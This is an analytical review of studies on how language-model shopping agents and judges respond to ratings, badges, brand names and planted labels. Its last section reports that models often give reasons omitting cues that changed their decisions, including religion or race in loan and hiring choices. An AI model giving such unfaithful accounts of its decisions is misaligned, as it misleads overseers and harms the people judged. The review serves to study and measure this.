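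But an agent that simply weighed the cues against each other would show the same pattern. Suppose it adds up weights, as in the choice model fitted to ACES. If one product has much higher ratings, the agent already picks it almost every time, and a lower price can't raise that rate much further. If the ratings are equal, the agent picks each product about 50% of the time, so a lower price can raise the rate much more. Effects measured in percentage points therefore grow as other differences disappear, even if the weights never change.

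GPT-5's own figures allow a check, because the second and third sets use the same pairs. Let $n$ be the weight of a nudge and $b$ the weight of being cheaper, both in log-odds, and let $\sigma$ convert log-odds into a probability. When ratings and prices are equal, the nudge effect is $2\sigma(n)-1$. Setting this to 0.533 gives $n\approx1.19$. The price effect of 75.5 points in the second set gives $b\approx2.30$, after allowing for the nudges in two thirds of those trials. In that set, GPT-5 should then pick the cheaper product with log-odds of $b+n$ if it carries the nudge and $b-n$ if the other product does. The predicted nudge effect is

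$$\sigma(b+n)-\sigma(b-n)=\sigma(3.49)-\sigma(1.11)\approx0.22$$

The observed effect was 21.7 points. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores viewing order and treats all ten nudges as equally strong. It is less accurate for some other models, predicting 23 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose effect was 36.8, and 53 points for Claude Sonnet 4, whose effect was 43.8.

A strict ranked list explains the choices even less well. If price ranked above the nudge, the nudge would have no effect in pairs with equal ratings and different prices, yet it moved GPT-5's choices by 21.7 points in those pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't fit the proposed order, since equalising the ratings did not increase its preference for cheaper products. Llama 4 Maverick fits a strict list best. With equal ratings, it bought the cheaper product about 97% of the time, almost regardless of the nudge,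 but a very large weight on price would produce the same result.

A looser version of the list could still hold if agents treat small price gaps as ties. A nudge should then have its full effect when prices are nearly equal and none once the gap is too large to count as a tie. Under a weighted trade-off, the effect should fade gradually as the gap grows.

The researchers' second argument that agents follow simple rules is that the size of an advantage hardly seemed to matter. In a separate set of pairs, agents preferred the cheaper product, but a much bigger price gap added little to that preference. However, these pairs compared different products at their ordinary prices. A product that costs twice as much as another in the same category is often better, and an agent that took this into account would also respond weakly to the gap. To separate the two explanations, one would have to change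 the price of the same product.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one product. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the agent chose it only half the time. The main results come from seven mostly older models, and only GPT-4o was tested on the full set of sentences.

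At equal prices, six of the sentences each won at least 95% of the choices. The price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so a sentence that wins 95% of the choices between near-identical products may be worth less than 2% of the price. The range also shows that the size of the price gap mattered. If agents had looked only at which product was cheaper, either the first small increase would have cancelled all six effects or no increase would have cancelled any, depending on whether agents ranked price or the sentence higher.

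These premiums are far below the 92% that Claude Sonnet 4's choices implied for the "Overall Pick" badge. A shop's endorsement may carry more weight than a seller's sentence, and the models differ too. The products here also differ much less from one another. Paying more for one of two otherwise identical coffee machines is hard to justify, but on a page of eight different products, a higher price may seem to buy something extra. How much extra money a cue is worth therefore depends on how else the options differ.

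On this evidence, most agents weigh cues against each other and give ratings a lot of weight. When products differ in only one way, agents respond to that difference so strongly that they can seem to be working down a ranked list of cues.

### When is following a rating or badge a mistake?

In their main trials, neither of the 2025 experiments told the agent what the user liked, so a strong preference for high ratings is not in itself an error. Some choices are errors whatever the user wants, such as paying more for an identical product or choosing the lower-rated of two otherwise identical products. Choosing a product because of the order in which the agent opened the tabs is also an error, since that order is not evidence about the products.

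The effect of the top row is harder to judge, because the agent wasn't told that the order was random and may have treated it as a sign of relevance. That assumption can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 favored the second column over the first, since a page sorted by relevance normally starts at the top left.

A badge raises a similar problem, because the agent couldn't know that the experimenters had assigned it at random. If a shop awards the badge based on rating, price and number of reviews, it should add almost nothing for a shopper who can already see those facts, and an agent that rewards it is counting the same evidence twice. By the fitted weights, the "Overall Pick" badge had about the same effect on GPT-4.1's choices as 0.1 extra stars, compared with 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those effects are large if the badge mostly repeats the rating, but reasonable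 if the shop also uses information that the page doesn't show, such as how often buyers return the product.

Ratings may deserve less weight than agents give them. Cherep and colleagues cite research from 2016 showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. Some ratings also rest on very few reviews. One example trial in their paper included a headset with a 70% rating from two reviews. A careful shopper would mostly ignore that score. The ABxLab and ACES analyses don't show whether the agents did the same, because the ABxLab analysis leaves out the number of reviews and the ACES formula adds the effects of rating and review count separately. Testing this would require a term that lets a rating's weight grow with the number of reviews.

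The agents' disagreements are also evidence of error. All three agents in ACES were told to choose for a typical person, so when they differ on what that person would pay, at least one must be wrong. For 0.1 more stars, GPT-4.1 would accept a 67% higher price, while Gemini 2.5 Flash would accept only a 28% higher one.

Buecheler and colleagues stress that paying more for a product with a cue doesn't by itself prove that an agent is biased, since a claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be informative. They avoid this difficulty by comparing two wordings of the same fact. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. An agent should pay nothing extra for the first wording, yet the premium for it was one of the largest in the study.

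## How much does a brand name count?

Allouah and colleagues left the brand names in their mock shop unchanged. Measuring brand bias requires changing the name while keeping the rest of the listing the same.

### One real brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) studied the effect of brand names on recommendations for skincare, where buyers can learn little about quality from a listing. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, in English and Chinese. Each model read a list of ten moisturisers, exfoliants, sunscreens or cleansers and recommended one to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. One product came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names, such as HydraSync Therapy. The researchers had discarded any invented name that returned more than 100 Google results or that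 a model seemed to recognise.

The ten products, only one of which was a real brand, had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. A model that ignored the name would recommend the real brand 10% of the time, but the three models recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

The researchers then showed the models pairs of brands, one real and one invented, and gave each brand either good or bad specifications. The table shows how often the models chose the real brand.

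| | Invented brand has good specifications | Invented brand has bad specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand has good specifications | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Real brand has bad specifications | 3.0% | 96.7% |

When only the invented brand had good specifications, the real brand won between 1.7% and 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product. Even those wins may be mostly noise, because the real brand also lost 4.2% of the time when it had both the known name and the better specifications.

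To find out how big an advantage the invented product needed to beat the brand name, Chu and Hou improved its rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients, one at a time. It won 4–6% of the time with no advantage and 64–80% with the smallest advantage they tested. They estimate that the two products would win equally often if the invented one had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews.

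These break-even points come from drawing a straight line between two measurements. For ratings, the first step works out at 0.1 stars. The invented product won 6.0% of the time without it and 64.3% with it, so the line crosses 50% at

$$0.1\times\frac{50-6.0}{64.3-6.0}\approx 0.075$$

The data show only that the average crosses 50% somewhere below 0.1 stars.

That average also combines very different results from the three models. With the first step in rating, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5%, so no rating advantage in the test made it choose the invented brand more often than not. If the other two models started near zero, their break-even points would be about 0.05 stars for GPT-4o-mini and 0.06 for Gemini. Claude doesn't reject unknown brands outright, though. The 3.0% in the table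 is an average over all three models, so Claude can have chosen the worse-specified real brand at most about 9% of the time.

The wording of the prompt may have understated how much the brand counts in ordinary use. The template for choices between two products includes the instruction to decide "based on description, price, rating, and review count", which leaves out the brand.

The pattern extends beyond skincare. In a smaller test with USB-C cables and AA batteries, Anker and Duracell won every valid trial against nine invented brands with the same specifications. The estimated break-even point was 0.13 stars for the cables and 0.07 for the batteries.

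### Why the name can decide every tie and explain 1.2% of the ranking

In another experiment, Chu and Hou had the models rank lists of ten products while varying a product's brand, specifications and position in the list. Over 14,395 valid trials, specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. The average ranks, where 1 is best, show how a brand can win every tie and still explain so little of the variance.

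| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

A product with high specifications ranked first and one with low specifications ranked last or nearly last, whatever its name. The name made much difference only for products with medium specifications, where it changed the ranking by about four places. Specifications explained so much of the variance partly because the experiment included very good and very bad products.

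The 1.2% also depends on how often the real brand was the product being ranked. Averaged over the three rows, the gap between real and invented brands is about 1.5 places. If $p$ is the share of real brands among the ranked products, brand contributes

$$p(1-p)\times 1.5^2$$

to the variance in rank. That is 0.56 if half the ranked products are real brands and 0.20 if a tenth are. The published shares fit a $p$ of about a tenth. With equal numbers of real and invented brands, the same behaviour would have given brand a share of about 3%.

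The result on identical products doesn't show how much a model values the brand name, because a model that valued it at one cent could produce the same 670 wins as one that valued it at ten dollars. The break-even point is more informative, but it also comes from otherwise identical products, so it may not hold on a page of varied ones.

### Claims that resemble evidence

Chu and Hou conclude that brand works as a tie-breaker, so anything resembling a sign of quality can outweigh it. To test this, they kept the specifications equal and added a made-up claim to the invented product's description, saying that dermatologists had helped develop it and that a peer-reviewed trial had confirmed its effect. The product won 73.3% of the time, about as often as it would with a rating 0.17 stars higher. A claim that stocks were limited raised its share only to 11.6%. Like the multimodal judges that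 Cai and colleagues tested, these models responded more to specific supporting claims than to sales pressure. The models had no way to detect that the trial was invented, and a real one would be a good reason to buy.

A result from longer lists fits the tie-breaker account less well. When one of nine invented brands made the clinical claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine made it, the real brand's share was 93.8%, even though its own description still lacked the claim. The options were not tied, because each rival had an apparent advantage that usually beat the real brand one on one.

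Chu and Hou explain that a claim loses its force once everyone makes it. That accounts for why the claim no longer helped a model choose among the nine products that made it, but not for why it stopped counting against the tenth. Perhaps the models discounted the claim, as a careful shopper would, because all nine products cited a trial of the same size with the same result. If so, they used the known name as evidence that one seller was more credible than the others, not just as a tiebreaker.

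### The same page under another name

Real product pages differ in many ways at once, so a name could matter less there than in a list of near-copies. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested this in *The Popular Get More Popular* with 24 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. For each question, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked five real product pages without searching the web. The researchers replaced the brand, product name and web address of one page and kept every other word. They picked a page that had ranked near the middle in a trial run, so it could move up or down.

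The page's average rank fell from 3.21 under its true brand to 3.65 under an invented one, a loss of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). All four models ranked it worse under the invented brand, by amounts ranging from 0.24 places for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT-5.5. For comparison, the page ranked 0.27 places better when it came first in the prompt than when it came last. Rewriting it in a clearer or more authoritative style, with the same facts, improved its rank by only 0.02 places.

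About a third of the loss came from the product name. Keeping the true brand but inventing a product name lowered the ranking by 0.14 places, mostly on pages whose text the models could recognise without any names. The invented brand name accounted for the other 0.30 places.

Monaco and colleagues also put the names of other real brands on the page. For each question they used a better-known brand and a less-known one, and on average people searched Google for the better-known brand more than 200 times as often. The better-known brand gained only 0.05 places over the less-known one (interval −0.11 to 0.22), while the less-known brand beat the invented one by 0.19. So when a model is given the page, whether it recognizes the brand at all seems to matter more than how famous the brand is.

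This could mean that models penalise unknown names rather than reward known ones. Chu and Hou reject that explanation because an invented brand needs only a small advantage to win. But all their comparisons set a known name against unknown ones, so a small penalty for unknown names would fit their results as well as a small bonus for known ones.

Fame matters more when the model names the brands itself. In a separate audit of 19,200 answers from three of the models, Monaco and colleagues found that the most-searched fifth of brands appeared more often than others. With web search on, the models mentioned them about 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The audit can't rule out that some of those brands are also better.

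### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested whether models recommend the brand they name first, as they would if they went by familiarity alone. He used 102 models and 42 kinds of product or service, from running shoes to search engines. In some runs he asked a model to name a brand. In others he asked it to recommend one and then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

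In 26 of the 42 categories, models most often named one brand but most often picked another. For example, they named Nike most often but picked Brooks, and the same happened with Chrome and Firefox, and with Delta and Singapore Airlines. When asked to name a brand, a model gave its own most common answer 89% of the time, but that brand made up only 31% of its picks. The model still included the brand in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When it did, it listed the brand first 60% of the time but picked it only 37% of the time.

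This is evidence against one form of attribute substitution, in which a model judges a brand's quality by how easily the brand comes to mind. It doesn't show how models weigh a brand against other facts, because the questions included no prices, product details or user needs.

Parikh traced the difference through the training of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B, whose developers published a copy after each stage. The base models already linked the recommended brands with advice. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. But the biggest change in picks came at a later stage called direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. At that stage, the probability of choosing the commonly picked brand over the commonly named one rose by 24, 16 and 11 percentage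 points.

The training pairs contained almost no brand recommendations. A search of 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3 found only three requests of this kind in which the better answer named the brand that models commonly pick. The preference may come from the LLM judge that decided which answers were better. GPT-4o rated Tulu's training answers, and training on those ratings moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A judge's brand preferences could therefore pass to a shopping agent through texts about other subjects.

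The evidence for that is weak. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 14 points, and Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. The timing is also less clear for OLMo 3 7B. The shift appears in the probabilities the model assigns to each brand, but its sampled answers hardly change until the next stage of training.

### Is a known name good evidence?

A well-known brand has many past customers and a reputation to lose, and Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often come with better quality control. If so, a rational chooser would pick the known name every time between otherwise identical listings, even if the brand is only weak evidence of quality. The known brand's 670 wins out of 670 are therefore not evidence of overweighting.

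Models might even give the name too little weight. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star. With 5,000 reviews per product, as in the skincare test, a gap of 0.1 stars is about five standard errors, so it isn't chance. But sellers can buy reviews, and a shopper might want a bigger gap before trying an unknown brand's exfoliant. GPT-4o-mini usually switched to the unknown brand for 0.1 stars, while Claude usually stayed with the known brand at every rating advantage tested, so at least one of them would be wrong for any given shopper.

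If a model uses a company's name as evidence of quality, the name should count for more in the field where the company earned its reputation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found this pattern when they attached the names of different retailers to similar products. Their twelve models, most of them small, chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but 51% for groceries. Familiarity with the name alone would have helped Best Buy equally in both categories. Other results fit this explanation less well. The models often judged a news outlet's prestige differently when the text gave its founding year instead of its age.

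If a name stands in for a missing fact, adding that fact to the page should also weaken the preference. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with retailers in *Source Preference in the Wild*. When a user had asked for a certain price and the listings gave none, some agents argued that their preferred shop was usually cheap. The researchers then added the same suitable price to both products. The preferred shop's share fell in all five models tested, from 87.6% to 59.3% for Tulu 3 8B but only from 96.4% to 93.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Guesses about price therefore explain part of the preference. The rest could come from familiarity or from guesses about other missing details, such as the returns policy.

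In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The product descriptions alone determined which was better, so a model that read them well didn't need the shop's name. When the trained models then compared equally good products, they chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time, while models trained with an even split stayed near 50%. A model can thus keep favoring a name that was associated with quality in training even when it can already see the quality in the description, and so count quality twice, as it can with a badge.

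Parikh's results suggest that a tendency towards less obvious answers may influence brand choices, along with reliability and familiarity. The training stage that changed brand choices also changed choices among things without brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B chose pesto 5% of the time before any of this training and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Pesto is no more reliable than ketchup, so the same tendency may explain some of the shift in brands.

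One could test whether a model favors a brand name because it is familiar or because it suggests reliability by training the model on documents about invented brands. Some brands would appear in thousands of documents and others in a few dozen, enough for the model to learn their record. Half the brands in each group would have low failure rates and half high ones. The model would then choose between listings that differ only in brand name. If it uses the name as evidence of reliability, it should prefer a rarely mentioned brand with a good record to a frequently mentioned one with a bad record, and if it goes by familiarity, it should do the reverse. Adding the same laboratory-measured failure rate to both listings should then remove a preference based on reliability but not one based on familiarity.

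Song and colleagues tested half of this design in their training experiment, varying how often each shop had the better product but not how often its name appeared. Monaco and colleagues propose testing real brands founded after a model's training ended. This would avoid the artificiality of invented names, but it couldn't separate the two explanations, because a new brand is both unfamiliar and unproven.

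## Do the reasons a model gives mention the cue that moved it?

When researchers change a label, a name or a single sentence and a model's choice changes with it, the model's written reasons usually don't mention that cue. They are mostly about the merits of the options. Some models' reasons do mention such cues, but the cues still affect their choices.

### Planted hints

Researchers study this by planting a cue in the prompt, checking that it changes the model's answer, and searching the written reasoning for any mention of it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models toward particular answers. The models justified those answers in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning the manipulation. Chen and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Models trained to reason at length often followed the hint but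 rarely mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports fairly high rates of openness about hints for 12 reasoning models. A Claude Sonnet judge rated the reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. A second method, a two-stage pipeline, gave an average of 82.6%. The Sonnet judge rated OLMo-3.1-32B-Think as more faithful than the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think (81.0% against 56.9%), but the pipeline rated the smaller model higher (80.2% against 71.9%). Rates from studies that score the reasoning differently are therefore hard to compare.

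### Labels on unchanged answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied this method to LLM judges, using 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. At the end of the prompt they added a sentence about each text, saying for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. Then they swapped the labels without moving the texts. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges from 2024 and 2025 and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

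Both papers report a verdict shift rate, which is how much the verdicts change when the labels swap places, and a cue acknowledgement rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label. For example, GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. That is a shift of 30 percentage points, yet none of its rationales mentioned the date.

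The table shows the 2026 results for the short stories. A positive shift means the judge favoured the 2025 label or the "educated" label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
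| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories depended mostly on the date label, but its rationales never mentioned the label. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales on the ELI5 answers. Its verdicts still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the date did not stop it from affecting the choice.

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report the difference between two selection rates. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks whichever text has the 2025 label, and $b$ the share in which it picks whichever has the 1950 label. In the other pairs, it picks the same text both times. Then

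$$\text{share of verdicts that change}=a+b,\qquad \text{published shift}=a-b$$

Claude 3 Haiku must therefore have changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories. But as with aggregate position bias, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so Gemma's shift of 0 for ethnicity on ELI5 doesn't show that the label had no effect on its choices. The paper's results support its conclusion that gender and ethnicity labels hardly affect these judges only on average.

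The acknowledgement rate has a different weakness, because it covers all the rationales, including those for verdicts that the label did not change, where there was no influence to acknowledge. Qwen's 57% therefore doesn't measure how often it mentioned the date when the date affected its verdict. Rates of zero are easier to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku wrote at least 142 rationales for story pairs in which its verdict followed the label, and none mentioned the date.

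Following a label is not always a mistake. A judge might reasonably suspect that a scientific explanation from 1950 is out of date, though 1950 is hardly a credible date for an answer from Reddit. A story's date says much less about its quality. This difference may explain why Qwen and Gemma mentioned the date often on ELI5 but almost never on LitBench:

| Judge | Shift, ELI5 | Mentioned, ELI5 | Shift, LitBench | Mentioned, LitBench |
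|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |

The date had about the same influence for both kinds of text, but the judges almost never mentioned it where it would have been a poor reason. Perhaps these judges mention a cue mainly when it sounds like a good reason. The ethnicity labels don't fit this explanation, since Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 rationales. Some of those rationales may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it, and the published rates don't separate these from rationales that endorsed it.

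Marioriyad and colleagues also suggest that open models are more transparent than closed ones, but only Gemma and Qwen support this. Llama 3 70B, also open, never mentioned the date and rarely mentioned education. The 2026 paper also does not independently confirm GPT-4o's date bias, because its figures for that model are the same as those in *The Silent Judge*.

In both studies the judge had to output its choice before giving "a brief explanation of why this response is better", so the explanation can't have produced the choice. The judge was also asked about the merits of the text, not about everything that influenced its choice, so a judge that cites clarity or originality has followed its instructions.

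### Reasoning before the decision

Hiring experiments show that models can leave a cue out of the reasons they give, even when they reason before deciding. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models screened résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. The models favoured Black and female candidates when the prompts included realistic details about the employer or told the models to be highly selective.

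The researchers examined the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in conditions with a statistically significant bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found a justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason at length. It gave Black and female candidates a 10–11% higher interview rate, and its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning on those résumés never acknowledged race or gender.

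The omission of race is less surprising than the omission of a date, because every prompt told the model not to discriminate. Reasoning that cited race as a reason for the decision would have shown the model disobeying that instruction.

### Searching for unmentioned cues

The studies above tested cues that the researchers had chosen in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for cues. A language model reads a few dozen applications and proposes features that might affect a decision. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The target model then decides on both versions. If the decisions differ significantly more often in one direction than in the other, the feature has an effect. A detector then checks whether the reasoning cites the feature in the pairs where the decision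 flipped. If it is cited in no more than 30% of those pairs, the researchers call the feature an unverbalized bias.

The study tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Besides race and gender, the search found less obvious cues. The two Gemma 3 models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. QwQ-32B invited candidates to interview 4.0 points more often if they spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. Many other features, such as how near a candidate lived, also had significant effects, but the models discussed these openly.

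In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 saw two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

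That percentage needs a better baseline than 100%, because some decisions would flip for reasons unrelated to religion. The study used McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction, $D_+$ and $D_-$:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(D_+-D_-)^2}{D_++D_-}$$

A 3.7-point effect over 2,500 applications means that about 92 more decisions flipped in the main direction than against it. The published p-value, about 0.0000009, corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of about 24, so there were roughly $92^2/24\approx 350$ flips in total. If the flips against the main direction were noise, an equal number in the main direction probably were too, and religion would have caused only about 92 of the 350 flips, or 26%. A model that cited religion exactly when it mattered would therefore cite it in 26% of flipped pairs, which is below the 30% threshold and would still be classified as an unverbalized bias. Claude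 cited religion in 12.4% of flipped pairs, about half that rate, so it probably did leave religion out in many cases where it mattered, but the omission is smaller than it first appears.

The detector seems fairly sound. Two of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand, and the detector agreed with them 84% of the time. Its errors were mostly finding mentions that the researchers did not see, which would make it miss unverbalized biases rather than report false ones. A third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although all of them passed a stricter significance test. A less precise method of calculating the intervals could explain this.

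Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Of 30 unverbalized biases found in the other models, the search excluded 10 for Grok because Grok mentioned the feature and 17 because the effect was not significant.

But a model can mention a cue without acknowledging that it influenced the decision. Grok treated an applicant's background as a point in favour of university admission, while in loan decisions it wrote that such details were irrelevant. The researchers count both as mentions. If the background did affect a loan decision, calling it irrelevant would be more misleading than not mentioning it.

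### Does the explanation change with the label?

Instead of looking for a mention of the cue, one can test whether the explanation changes when the cue does. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if neither its verdict nor its explanation depends on irrelevant labels. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the labels, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. For any measurable property $\phi$ of the explanation, such as its similarity to another text, cue invariance requires

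$$P(r\mid X,C)=P(r\mid X),\qquad E[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=E[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

This test can catch an influence that a search for mentions of the cue would miss. In the loan example, neither explanation cites religion, but the two treat the same debt ratio differently. However, the test does not measure honesty, because a judge that openly wrote "I prefer this one because it is newer" would fail, and one that gave the same stock explanation every time could pass.

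The researchers tested five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters each), mostly on two paraphrases of a summary by the same language model. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels that attributed the first to a language model and the second to an older extraction program, with those labels reversed, and with uninformative badges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the first summary in 1,000 comparisons under the basic prompt, which asked for a verdict and then a short explanation.

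| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Reversed labels | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Every judge's verdicts clearly changed when labels appeared, but the judges did not simply follow the labels. A judge that favoured the summary attributed to a language model should have shifted its choices to summary 2 when the labels were reversed, and none did. The labels might have strengthened a preference for the first slot, but the researchers write that they randomised the order, so the result is hard to explain.

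In another condition, the judges first chose with reversed labels and then learned the original ones. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. No condition repeated the question without correcting the labels, so being asked again may have caused some of these changes.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. For pairs in which the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured how far the explanation moved from the one written without labels:

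$$\delta=\frac{1-\cos(e_{\text{labelled}},e_{\text{unlabelled}})}{2}$$

The cosine compares numerical representations of the two texts and is 1 if the representations point in the same direction. Under this formula, the published average of about 0.75–0.81 would require cosines of −0.5 or lower. Explanations of the same verdict about the same summaries should normally have a positive cosine, so the average was probably calculated differently.

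A second measure is the share of explanations closer in meaning to a description of the summary the label favoured than to a description of the other summary. The highest value, for Mistral-7B, was about 0.43. Explanations unrelated to either label could easily score about 0.5, so 0.43 doesn't show that the labels shaped the wording without the same figure for unlabelled pairs. Although the study is good evidence that labels change verdicts, it is poor evidence about how they change explanations.

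### What shopping agents write down

Shopping agents leave a longer record. In the two-product shop built by Cherep and colleagues, each agent wrote down its thoughts and kept notes before every action. The researchers used GPT-4o to mark whether these records mentioned price, ratings, the nudge or anything else.

They report that the mentions matched the measured effects well, with more influential attributes appearing more often in the records. They could not clearly see their proposed ranking of cues in the records. They also warn that these records may not reflect how the agents decided, and that GPT-4o may have misread the records, since it assigned many reasons to "other".

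The match is weaker evidence of faithful reasoning than it sounds, because the task told the agents to visit every tab and record all the information they might need. They would therefore mention prices and ratings even if they ignored them later. In one printed example, an agent noted a headset's price, its rating and the nudge (a warning that buyers could not return the headset) before it had seen the other product. These notes show that the agent had read the nudge, but not that the nudge affected its choice.

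The analysis also had no separate category for the order in which the agent viewed the products. GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by that order, but even if it had recorded this accurately, the reason would have counted as "other". The results therefore can't show whether agents mention viewing order, the cue that is hardest to defend.

### Why the reasons leave cues out

**Brevity** is the simplest explanation for why a judge leaves out the cue. The planted-label studies asked for a short reason, and a judge that gives only one or two points may omit a minor influence. But Qwen mentioned the date in most of its ELI5 rationales in the same format, and the date was not a minor influence on Claude 3 Haiku.

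Another possible explanation is that the judge writes its reasons after its verdict. Once it has output "1", it has to explain why the first answer is better, and it can find plenty of material in the text. This could explain many of the cases in the planted-label studies where the reasons don't mention the label. It can't explain the hiring results, because those models reasoned first. They may still have settled on a decision before writing any reasoning, in which case it would matter little whether the reasoning came before or after the verdict.

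The model may also be unable to report the cause. A label could make an answer seem clearer or more original to the model, and the rationale would then describe that impression accurately without mentioning the label. The loan example fits this account, since the religious affiliation seems to have changed how much weight the model gave the debt ratio. The account also fits the argument that the stocking shoppers described their comparisons honestly and missed only the effect of position.

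Karvonen and Marks found patterns of activation associated with race and gender in four open models. Neutralising these patterns reduced the hiring bias to below 2.5%, so the models did represent the information that affected their decisions. But a model can represent a candidate's race without having any usable record that race changed its decision. The planted-label studies can't show whether the judges had a usable record of the label's effect, because the judges were never asked directly whether the label had affected the verdict.

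Training may discourage models from naming certain cues. Developers have reasons to train models not to cite race or gender as grounds for a decision, and the difference between Grok and GPT-4.1 suggests that developers' choices matter. But most of the judges also never mentioned the date of a story, which carries no similar taboo. Training may more broadly reward explanations about content because people find them more convincing. Training a model to reason does not seem to fix the problem alone. Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unverbalized biases in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without that training.

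An experiment could separate some of these explanations by changing only the request, asking some judges for a brief reason and others for a list of every part of the prompt that affected their choice, including labels. If judges asked for the list named the date only when it had changed their verdict, the need to be brief or the wording of the original request would explain why judges had left it out. If they named it equally often whether or not it had changed their verdict, they would probably be guessing from what was in the prompt. If they still left it out, the cause would more likely be training or a lack of access to what had affected their choice.

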